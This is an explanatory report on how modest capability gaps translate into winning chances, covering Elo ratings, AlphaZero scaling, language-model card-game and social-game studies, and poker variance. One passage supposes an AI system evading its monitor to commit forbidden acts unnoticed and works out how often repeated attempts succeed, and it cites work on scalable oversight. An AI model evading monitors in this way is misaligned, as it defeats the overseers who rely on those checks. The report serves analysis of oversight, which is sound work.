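# How modest capability gaps between agents affect who wins: evidence from games, bargaining, persuasion, debate, deception and oversight

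## Capability gaps, ratings and the chance of winning

A capability gap is a difference in general ability between two agents, whether people or AI systems. It matters when the two compete, and also when one has to persuade, judge or supervise the other. How often the more capable agent wins, and by how much, depends heavily on the kind of contest. A chess master will score nine points out of ten against a decent club player, but a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) may beat a smaller one on almost every test and change readers' opinions hardly any more than the smaller one does.

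### General capability and contest skill

General capability is how well an agent does across many kinds of task, while contest skill is how well it does against opponents at one particular game or task. A gifted mathematician who has never played chess has high general capability but almost no contest skill at chess. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by using a general rating for each AI model and separate ratings for the games it plays. Researchers have to measure a capability gap outside the contest they want to explain, because otherwise it would be true by definition that the more capable agent usually wins.

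Contest skill is fairly easy to measure by having the agents play each other many times and recording the results. General capability has no such direct test, so researchers use proxies.

The most common proxy for capability is a score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their formula, a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They concede that no single number really captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding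 benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The estimates are also imprecise. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes a rescaled version of the measure, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, with a range of 147 to 156, and Claude Opus 4.7, from the following year, at 156, with a range of 153 to 164.

Leaderboards offer a second proxy. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The votes reflect what people like, which is not quite the same as ability. Developers can also train for them, so a rating can partly reflect skill specific to Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test set of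 Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Some studies measure capability by the inputs to training, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the amount of computation. These measures work best within one family of models built the same way. They give misleading comparisons between models from different years, because training methods improve and the same computation produces more capability. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text, avoids that problem. However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

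A model that leads overall can be far ahead on some tasks and behind on others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, 98 points ahead of the next model, but fifth on its leaderboard for work with documents, according to a newsletter tally by Doroshenko.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, as Berg recounts in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the higher-rated player's expected score is

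expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to 0.76.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The effect of a rating gap is clearer from the odds in the last column than from the percentages. The odds are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. They equal 10^(d/400), so every additional 400 points multiplies them by ten. The first 400 points raise the stronger player's expected score from 50% to 91%. The next 400 add only eight percentage points, but they cut the weaker player's expected share from one point in 11 to one in 101.

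An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is higher than the chance of winning whenever draws are possible. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted separate formulas for wins, draws and losses to 7.67 million games. The formulas give a 2500-rated player with the white pieces a 60% chance of beating a 2300-rated opponent, a 33% chance of drawing and a 7% chance of losing. For 1900 against 1700, the same gap, the chances are 68%, 20% and 12%. The expected scores are nearly equal (76% and 78%), but the weaker player is considerably more likely to win at the lower level.

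### Where ratings come from

The Elo formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives each player a positive number for strength, and a player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 10 should score 10/11, or 91%, against a player of strength 1. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-ten logarithm of this strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*), and substituting this relation into the Bradley–Terry fraction produces the Elo formula.

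To fit ratings to a table of results, a program starts from a guess, works out the expected score for every pairing, and adjusts the ratings until the expected scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Suppose Ann scores 75 out of 100 against Bob, which is odds of 3 to 1, or a gap of 191 points. Bob scores 60 out of 100 against Carla, which is 1.5 to 1, or 70 points. Ann and Carla have never played each other, but the fitted ratings put Ann 261 points ahead and predict that she will score 82%. If they do play and Ann scores only 60%, no three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the program finds the ratings that come closest overall.

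Chess federations use the same idea to update ratings after each game. They subtract the player's expected score from the actual score, multiply the difference by a constant, and add the result to the player's rating. FIDE sets the constant between 10 for top players and 40 for newcomers. With a constant of 20, a player who was expected to score 76% and only draws loses about five points.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore means something only within the pool of players whose results produced it. Berg's data include a list of chess programs rated from games among themselves, some as high as 3,496. World champion Magnus Carlsen was rated 2,872 on the human list when Berg wrote. The difference between these numbers can't soundly predict results unless enough games connect the two lists.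 Weak connections also distort ratings within a single official list. In *FIDE rating changes*, vladchess compared FIDE's ratings for October 2024 with those of an independent system and found players from Sri Lanka, India and Vietnam heavily underrated. vladchess attributes this to national pools that seldom mix with others and to the high share of young players in some of them.

AI leaderboards rest on the same assumptions. Singh and colleagues write that Arena's ratings require a fair sample of comparisons, transitive results (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and a chain of comparisons connecting every model to every other. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before one release. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points. LMArena replied in *Our Response to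 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of this effect depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the critics had chosen that amount themselves. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, and under the Elo formula a 17-point gap gives the higher-rated copy an expected score of only 52%. Errors of this size change the order of models with similar ratings but matter much less for gaps of 100 points or more.

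### How well the formula predicts lopsided games

Chess is the best place to check the formula, because FIDE holds the results of millions of games between players of unequal rating. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises the federation, has checked it repeatedly. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) used 1.54 million games. The data in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) included 22,150 games between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) covered five years of play. For very large rating gaps, *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives Sonas's count of 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000.

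| Rating gap | Elo formula | Actual score | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 68% | five years to January 2024 | Sonas, 2024 |
| 240 | 80% | 76% | 2007–2010 | Sonas, 2011 |
| 400 | 91% | 88% | 2007–2010 | Sonas, 2011 |
| about 500 | 95% | 87% | 2017–2019 | Sonas, 2020 |
| over 600 | 97% or more | 96.5% | 2022–2023 | Friedel |
| 700 | 98% | 98% | 2007–2010 | Sonas, 2011 |

Favourites score less than the formula predicts, and the shortfall is largest at gaps of 200 to 400 points and among weaker players. It also grew over time. Players with a 400-point advantage scored 87% in 2008–2012 and 79% in 2021–2023, according to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*.

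The error seems to come mainly from the ratings and much less from the curve. In the 2011 data, the formula fitted well once Sonas shrank every rating gap to five sixths of its size. By 2024, the differences in performance between players rated 1000 to 2000 were only about 60% as large as their ratings implied. Sonas blames the way newcomers, many of them children, entered the list with ratings below their real strength. They took points from established players, who then took points from others, and the whole list stretched downwards. In March 2024, FIDE made a one-time increase to all ratings below 2000, compressing the 1000–2000 range into 1400–2000. Milvang applied a similar compression to the ratings in older games before fitting the win, draw and loss formulas. The expected scores those formulas imply stay within about three percentage points of the Elo curve for gaps of up to 600 points.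 Because the ratings were first adjusted to make them realistic, this is decent evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence that today's published ratings are right.

Berg found a mild underdog's bonus in 2.1 million games between people, mostly rated above 2000, but the opposite in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, where the stronger side did better than its rating predicted. For human players, the formula is accurate to within several percentage points and tends to overestimate the favourite's score. Upsets also remain possible at larger rating gaps than official tables imply. FIDE's table gives a player with a 750-point advantage an expected score of 100%, but the grandmasters in Friedel's article still dropped seven of a possible 199 points.

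### What counts as a modest gap

In this report, a *modest* gap is one of up to about 400 rating points. Across that range, the stronger side should score between just over 50% and about 90%. In chess, a gap of 400 points separates a strong club player rated 1800 from a master rated 2200. An 800-point gap, at which the stronger side should score 99%, is too large to count as modest.

For AI models, a modest gap is roughly that between a small and a large model of the same year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year up to late 2025. OpenAI's o3 stood 0.22 units above the smaller o3-mini, and GPT-4o stood 0.11 above GPT-4o mini. Arena's ratings from September 2026 put Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and three small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 1382, 1342 and 1317. By the Elo formula, Fable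 5's expected scores against them are 67%, 72% and 75%, so users would still prefer the small model's answer, or call a tie, in a good share of comparisons. This is probably partly because many everyday prompts are easy enough for both models, and the gap would be wider on hard work.

Many contests have outcomes other than a win or a loss. Negotiators divide money, persuaders change someone's beliefs, and an AI system that evades its monitor commits a forbidden act unnoticed. These outcomes are measured on scales that can't be converted into one another. A negotiator who takes 55% of the available gain in every deal always comes out ahead, but earns only about a fifth more than the other side. A monitor that catches 90% of forbidden acts has roughly the same success rate as a chess player with a 400-point rating advantage, but if the system it watches tries 50 times, about five attempts succeed.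 Starting conditions also matter, since a large enough material handicap can cancel a rating gap in chess.

General capability affects these outcomes only through skill at the contest itself. The conversion slope is the number of points of contest skill an agent gains for each extra point of general capability, and Engels and colleagues estimate it for several games. If one side leads by 200 points in general capability, a slope of 1 gives it a 200-point lead in the contest and an expected score of 76%. A slope of 0.5 reduces the contest lead to 100 points and the expected score to 64%, while a slope of 2 raises them to 400 points and 91%.

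## How general capability turns into skill at a particular game

How much a gain in general capability improves play differs a great deal from one game to the next. The cleanest measurements come from programs that can play only one game. The evidence on language models, which can attempt almost any game, is messier, and some of it conflicts.

### AlphaZero agents of different sizes

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns a board game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look several moves ahead. In 2022, Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with networks of many sizes on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained each size six times to average out luck, then rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and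 714 in Pentago by having them play one another.

In both games, the agents' Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Every tenfold increase in size therefore added the same number of points. Call this number *c*. On the Elo scale, adding *c* points multiplies a player's Bradley–Terry strength by 10^(c/400). In other words, strength is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power α, where α is *c*/400. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry fraction gives the expected score of an agent with N₁ parameters against an agent with N₂:

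expected score = 1 / (1 + (N₂/N₁)^α)

In a given game, an agent's chance of beating its opponent depends only on the ratio of their sizes. If the agent has size N₁ and its opponent has size N₂, that chance is 1/(1 + (N₂/N₁)^α). Neumann and Gros measured an α of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. In Connect Four, this gives an agent twice the size of its opponent a 65% chance of winning, and an agent ten times the size an 88% chance.

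The same derivation works for training compute, provided each agent's network is the best size for the amount of compute used. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games.

| Advantage over the opponent | Expected score, parameters (α = 0.88) | Expected score, compute (α = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 65% (106 points) | 59% (66 points) |
| 10 times | 88% (352 points) | 78% (220 points) |
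| 100 times | 98% (704 points) | 93% (440 points) |

Compute has a lower exponent than parameter count because extra compute has to cover more training as well as a larger network. With ten times the compute, the best network was only about four times as large. A lead of 400 points, the upper end of a modest gap, would take about 14 times the parameters or 66 times the compute.

These exponents don't apply to every game. From another researcher's results on small Hex boards, Neumann and Gros calculated a compute exponent of about 1.3, which would give an agent with ten times the compute an expected score of 95%. They had no firm explanation for the difference. Even within one game, the straight line doesn't always hold. Size helped less when the agents had trained only briefly, and it stopped helping near perfect play. In Connect Four, this happened when the largest agents came within ten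 rating points of a program that plays perfectly.

The law held only in part for checkers and Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that ratings in both games rose with agent size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play does not explain the fall in Oware, because agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros propose that agents learn the most common positions best. In Connect Four and Pentago, these are mostly early positions, because games soon diverge. Games of Oware and checkers tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions also come up very often. The largest agents became better at judging these endings and worse at judging the early positions that matter more to the result. Two games are thin evidence for this explanation, but they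 do show that a larger agent of the same design can be weaker.

### Language models in generated card games

An AlphaZero agent's size doesn't measure general ability, since an agent trained on Connect Four can't do anything else. Language models allow a better test, provided their training data didn't cover how to play the game. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program to generate new two-player card games with betting, all loosely related to poker. The program discards games that run too long, favour one seat or contain rules that almost never apply. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and from these the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

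One of the 50 games uses eight cards. Each player gets three cards and ten chips and must put three chips into the pot. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Some deals continue with a round of simultaneous choices or an offer to swap cards. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and every king subtracts three.

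Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Two models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither gained from having the better seat. The models had the rulebook from the start, but no information about who their opponent was or what happened in earlier deals.

Shadarevian and colleagues rated the models by chips rather than wins. The margin of a match is one player's gain minus the other's, so a model that takes three chips from its opponent has a margin of six. In their formula, the margin equals the first model's strength minus the second's, plus luck, and the twelve models' strengths add up to zero. They then repeated the calculation for the eight hardest games.

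| Model | Strength, all 50 games | Strength, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
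| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The best and worst models differ by 3.3 chips per game, so GPT-6 Astra should take about 1.6 chips from Llama 3.3 70B in an average deal. Most of this spread comes from Llama, as the other eleven models lie within 1.3 chips of one another. The top six are too close to rank with confidence, and Shadarevian and colleagues don't rank them. GPT-6 Astra's strength could plausibly be from 0.52 to 0.94, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 0.24 to 0.64. Their ranges also overlap on the hardest games.

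The order also depends on whether models are ranked by chips or by matches won. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models win often but win small pots, so a lead in chips is only a rough guide to the chance of winning a match.

On the eight hardest games, the spread between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 to 5.6 chips, a factor of 1.7. Two things inflate this figure. First, the researchers chose the formula for difficulty partly by looking at which kinds of game separated the models, so the hardest games were bound to show a wide spread. When they picked eight games by a measure that ignores the models' results, the spread was slightly smaller, at 5.2 chips. Second, harder games tend to have bigger pots. With the stakes equalised, the spread grows by a factor of 1.35, and with the strictest correction by only 1.12. Harder games seem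 to widen the gap between strong and weak models, but by perhaps a third rather than 70%.

### Why some games separate models more than others

Temporal contingency, the measure that doesn't use the models' results, describes how much the best action now depends on what will happen later in the deal. To calculate it, Shadarevian and colleagues took many decisions from simulated games and tried every available action against many possible continuations, varying the hidden cards and both sides' later play. The payoffs vary for three reasons. Some actions are better on average, some continuations are luckier whatever the player does, and some actions are better only in certain continuations. Temporal contingency is the share of the total variation due to the third reason.

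Suppose a player can bet or check. If betting always earns two chips more than checking, temporal contingency is zero, however much luck affects the final payoff. If betting wins a chip and checking loses one in half of the possible continuations, and the reverse happens in the other half, temporal contingency is one.

The strongest and weakest models differed by 1.8 chips in the third of the games with the lowest temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest. Game size, meaning the number of distinct situations a player can face, had nearly as large an effect. But bigger games have longer rulebooks, and text length explains more than half of Llama's extra trouble with them. Text length explains very little of the effect of temporal contingency.

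This is probably because rules of thumb work well when the best action doesn't depend on later events. A player who bets on strong hands and folds weak ones will do fine. The weakest models often fail even at this. Over half of their deficit against the top six came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the mistake that hurt their results most was calling a bet with a weak hand. The top models seldom make that mistake, so they gain an advantage over each other only in games where they must think through what each action leads to.

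The models' written reasoning fits this account. Another language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for depth of planning, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each extra point was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with high temporal contingency than in other games, though this doesn't show that planning caused the difference. The name "temporal contingency" also slightly overstates what the measure captures. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a one-move game of guessing a hidden coin would get the highest possible score, although planning couldn't help in it.

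The gap between strong and weak models shrank, however, on games where the best action depended on who the opponent was. In a further experiment, models played against fixed computer programs. When they could read the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as possible against it. When they couldn't, a single deal gave them little chance to work it out, and they got 81% and 71% of the way from the worst possible response to the best. Llama 3.3 70B got 53% of the way whether or not it could read the strategy.

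Longer contests give players a chance to learn an opponent's habits, so skill can matter even in a game with trivial rules. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 simple programs with predictable habits. Skill doesn't help in a single round against an unknown opponent, but over 300 rounds the strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had faced the same programs in an earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues also fitted small computer programs to the choices of both groups. The programs that best described the strongest models tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than those that best described the people.

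### Perfect play and new games

Easy games also separate models poorly because the better ones already play them almost perfectly. For 27 of their 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues computed an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. They then had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

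The researchers also checked 66,306 individual decisions in 24 of the solved games. On the easiest third of the games, the top models chose a move as good as any available 98% of the time, and the weakest models did so 89% of the time. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 99% overall and hardly fell on the harder games. But most of the hardest games are too large to solve, and only two of the 16 in that third had a known equilibrium, so perfect play on the solved games doesn't prove perfect play on the rest.

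Near-perfect play doesn't guarantee the largest winnings. In a game with only three cards, GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with the lowest card a fixed share of the time. Llama 3.3 70B called every bet, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff and finished well below average in that game. A cruder player that never bluffed would have done better against this opponent.

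A model's strength on the 50 games predicted its results in other games. The researchers predicted the ranking for ten newly generated betting games before anyone had played them, and its rank correlation with the actual ranking was 0.96. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. The researchers also built six quite different games, including a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which firms compete and a contract negotiation. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and reached 0.95 for all six together.

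General capability, as far as Arena's ratings capture it, was a weaker predictor. Arena's text leaderboard had a correlation of 0.75 with the original card-game ranking and 0.72 with the six new games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Arena but tied for fifth at cards, while GPT-6 Astra came fifth on Arena and first at cards. After correcting for Arena ratings, strength at cards still had a correlation of 0.90 with results on the six games, though the plausible range is wide (0.34 to 1.00) because only ten models took part. Language models therefore seem to have a fairly general skill at strategic games that user votes don't fully reflect. A scale built from difficult benchmarks might predict this skill better than Arena, but the researchers didn't test one.

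### Studies in which size predicts little

Other experiments found a much weaker link between general capability and skill at particular games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten downloadable models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on five classic games from economics. Every pair of models played each game 300 times, one round at a time. Across the games, the correlation between a model's size and its payoff was only 0.37, so size accounted for about 14% of the variation in payoff.

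The correlation was highest, at 0.66, in the Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. On a scale from 0 to 100, payoffs ran from 8 for Granite 4.1 8B to 49 for Llama 3.3 70B. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the correlation was 0.24 and all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6. The correlation was 0.12 in the stag hunt, where players do best if they cooperate but risk losing out if the other player doesn't. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best score in a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is always to bid what the item is worth to the bidder, and a small model can follow that rule as well as a large one.

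In several of these games, a model's score doesn't measure whether it beat its opponents. In the game of chicken, each player chooses whether to swerve or drive straight, and both suffer badly if neither swerves. Granite 4.1 3B always swerved and had the best average payoff, 87.5, even though a player who swerves earns less than an opponent who doesn't. Mammadli and colleagues recorded each model's own payoff, so a model could score well by avoiding crashes while earning less than its opponent in many individual encounters.

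*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games that involve trust, bluffing, trade or secret allegiances. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The paper used results from a 4,588-game tournament to fit Elo ratings for each group of games.

Hidden-role games, in which a secret minority tries to mislead the majority, separated the models. GPT-5-mini was rated 1139 and Qwen3-1.7B 857, which implies an expected score of 84% for GPT-5-mini against Qwen3-1.7B. The weakest models made basic mistakes. In Werewolves, villagers vote each day on whom to expel. When playing as a villager, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its votes against werewolves, while Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%, well below the 43% expected from random voting. In Chameleon, where players must hint at a secret word without revealing it to the one player who doesn't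 know it, five of the ten models said the word itself.

In games that involve negotiation, GPT-5-mini led with a rating of 1107, but the other nine models were within 27 points of one another, so even the best of the nine would have an expected score of at most 54% against the worst. The link between general capability and ratings also varied by type of game. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with ratings in hidden-role games, 0.56 with ratings in simple matrix games such as chicken, and −0.05 with ratings in the two competitive economic games. The last figure deserves less weight because the ranking in the economic games was unstable when He and colleagues split their data in half.

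Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but came first in three of the 22 games, including the minority game, in which players win by choosing the less popular of two options.

### Whether the games or the models explain the disagreement

The choice of games explains a good deal, because each of these studies found large differences between games with the same models. The card games show this most clearly. On the easiest third of them, every model except Llama 3.3 70B had a strength between −0.15 and +0.29 chips. On the hardest third, the same eleven models ranged from −1.01 to +1.29, a spread about five times as wide. Bigger pots and the way the researchers defined difficulty account for part of this increase. Even so, a study using only the easy games would have found little difference between most of the models, and so little for size or general capability to predict.

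In both Colonel Blotto and the generated card games, a more capable model gains an advantage only where its opponent still makes errors. Colonel Blotto is zero-sum, so models that play close to equilibrium can't gain on each other, and Mammadli and colleagues warn that this stops such games from separating models. The card games are zero-sum too, but the larger ones leave more room for mistakes. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to other games follows a similar pattern. It is flat at low capability, rises in the middle and is flat again at the top.

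Negotiation looks less like an exception when we consider the size of the differences between models as well as their ranking. Shadarevian and colleagues found that their negotiation game ranked ten models much as the card games did, with a correlation of 0.82, which seems to contradict the results of He and colleagues. But the gap between the strongest and weakest negotiators was only 0.7 times the standard deviation of payoffs from random play, compared with 2.4 to 4.7 times in the other five new games. Random offers may produce an unusually wide range of payoffs, which would make skill look less important. Still, both studies suggest that models differ fairly little in negotiation.

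A game's length probably also affects how widely models' ratings spread. In He and colleagues' tournament, the standard deviation of the ratings was 26 points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in games that continue until someone wins or loses. Many of the long games have hidden roles, so the effects of length and hidden roles are hard to separate. But the single-round games include Chameleon and another hidden-role game, which suggests that hidden roles alone don't produce a wide spread.

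Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study by Mammadli and colleagues, had the highest payoff in the Cournot duopoly but came last in the card-game tournament by two chips. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model with fewer than half as many parameters, beat it by an average of 2.5 chips per game. Mammadli and colleagues were therefore probably comparing models from the lower part of the capability range, and they measured capability by size, which is unreliable across models of different ages and designs.

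That can't be the whole explanation, because size predicts payoffs only sometimes even within a single family of models. The larger Llama and Qwen models each got a higher payoff than their smaller counterparts in four of the five games. But Granite 4.1 30B did no better than Granite 4.1 3B in any game and clearly worse in two.

A model's results depend partly on how readily it competes or takes risks. In the Cournot duopoly, most Granite and Mistral models held back production, while the Llama and Qwen models competed hard and earned more. In chicken, Granite 4.1 8B drove straight on in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. Among these three models, which share a developer and generation, risk-taking doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

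## Why the stronger player sometimes loses: chance, repetition and specialised opponents

The player who is better at a contest will probably win, but still loses some games. Some of these losses are due to luck, especially in card games. Repetition also matters, since an underdog can win at least one of ten games far more easily than a whole match. Some opponents have trained to beat one particular player, so their general strength is a poor guide to how they will do against that player.

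### How much of a game is skill

In a game of pure chance, everyone would score about 50% in the long run, so ratings fitted to the results would all be nearly the same. The more skill affects the results, the further apart the ratings of good and bad players are. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) fitted Elo-style ratings to millions of online matches. They compared the role of skill in different games using the standard deviation of the ratings, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

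To find out what the spread would be in a game that is half luck, they replaced every other result in their chess data with a coin toss. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), a press release about the study, gives the standard deviations:

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|
| Chess | over 170 |
| Chess with half the results replaced by coin tosses | 45 |
| Poker and skat (a German card game) | at most 30 |

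By this standard, poker and skat are more than half luck. Poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin tosses decided 75% of games. Go involves more skill than chess.

The Elo formula helps explain why coin tosses narrow the spread so much. A chess player with a 200-point advantage should score 76%. If a coin decides half the games, the same player scores 63%, equivalent to an advantage of only 92 points. If it decides three quarters of them, the advantage falls to 45 points. Larger gaps shrink even more. A player good enough to win every game of chess would score only 75% if a coin decided half the games, so no rating gap under those rules could exceed 191 points.

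The spread of ratings also depends on who is playing. In a study of online poker, Lambrecht found a narrower spread in games with higher stakes. Raising the stakes doesn't change the rules, so the spread probably narrows because weak players avoid expensive games, leaving players who are more alike. A narrow spread can therefore mean either that luck dominates or that the players are similar. Lambrecht also found a narrower spread in faster formats, and a wider one in Omaha than in Texas Hold'em, the more popular poker variant.

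Skill still shows in poker over enough games. According to Heidelberg University, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games after about a hundred. This probably means a 75% chance, because a 30-point advantage gives an expected score of 54%, and a player who wins 54% of games has a little over a 75% chance of being ahead after a hundred.

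### How many hands a poker match needs

Poker researchers measure results in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is a bet one player must make before seeing any cards. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). A single hand can swing by hundreds of big blinds (*PokerSkill*, 2026), so a short match is very weak evidence of who is better.

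Even long matches between programs and professionals have been inconclusive. The program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (2016). Because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, establishing an advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with the same confidence would take about (9/5)² times as many hands, or 260,000.

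In January 2017, a later program, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, and this time the result was statistically significant (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). The match lasted 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000 (Kim and Sandholm, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, 2026).

Researchers need fewer hands if they correct the results for luck. The standard method, AIVAT, starts with an estimate of how much each position is worth. After a card is dealt, it compares the new position's estimated value with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's winnings. It makes a similar correction for random choices by any player whose strategy the researchers know, such as their own program. These corrections average to zero over many hands, so they reduce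 the noise without favouring either side.

*DeepStack* (2017) reports that this method cut the standard deviation of the program's results against 33 professionals by 85%, which is equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. Matches of as few as 3,000 hands gave statistically significant results. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before the adjustment and 48.6 after it. The adjustment can also reverse the apparent result. Another program, Pluribus, finished a match against professionals with a loss, but the adjusted figures showed that it had played better than they had.

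Kim and Sandholm warn that researchers must fix the estimates of each position's value before they see the results. To show why, they tuned the estimates after the fact on 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match. Every player then appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss.

With the luck removed, 5,000 hands of poker are enough to tell a big language model from a small one. Provost and colleagues had models play that many against GTO Wizard AI, a program stronger than any human player. GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, lost 18 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano lost 190. But 5,000 hands were too few to rank the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20, with a margin of error of about 9 on the Claude figure.

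Small differences are hard to measure even when the outcome is just a win or a loss. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) notes that a win rate is still uncertain by about three percentage points either way after 1,000 games. Near a 50% win rate, that is about 20 rating points either way.

### Matches and single successes

Repetition helps the stronger player when the total number of wins decides the contest. Suppose a player has a 100-point advantage and wins 64% of games, with no draws. In a best-of-nine match, which takes five wins, this player's chance of winning rises to 81%.

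The same player would win a longer, best-of-25 match about 93% of the time. But halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed for a given chance of winning the match. For a 95% chance, a player with a 100-point advantage needs about 33 games and one with a 50-point advantage needs about 130.

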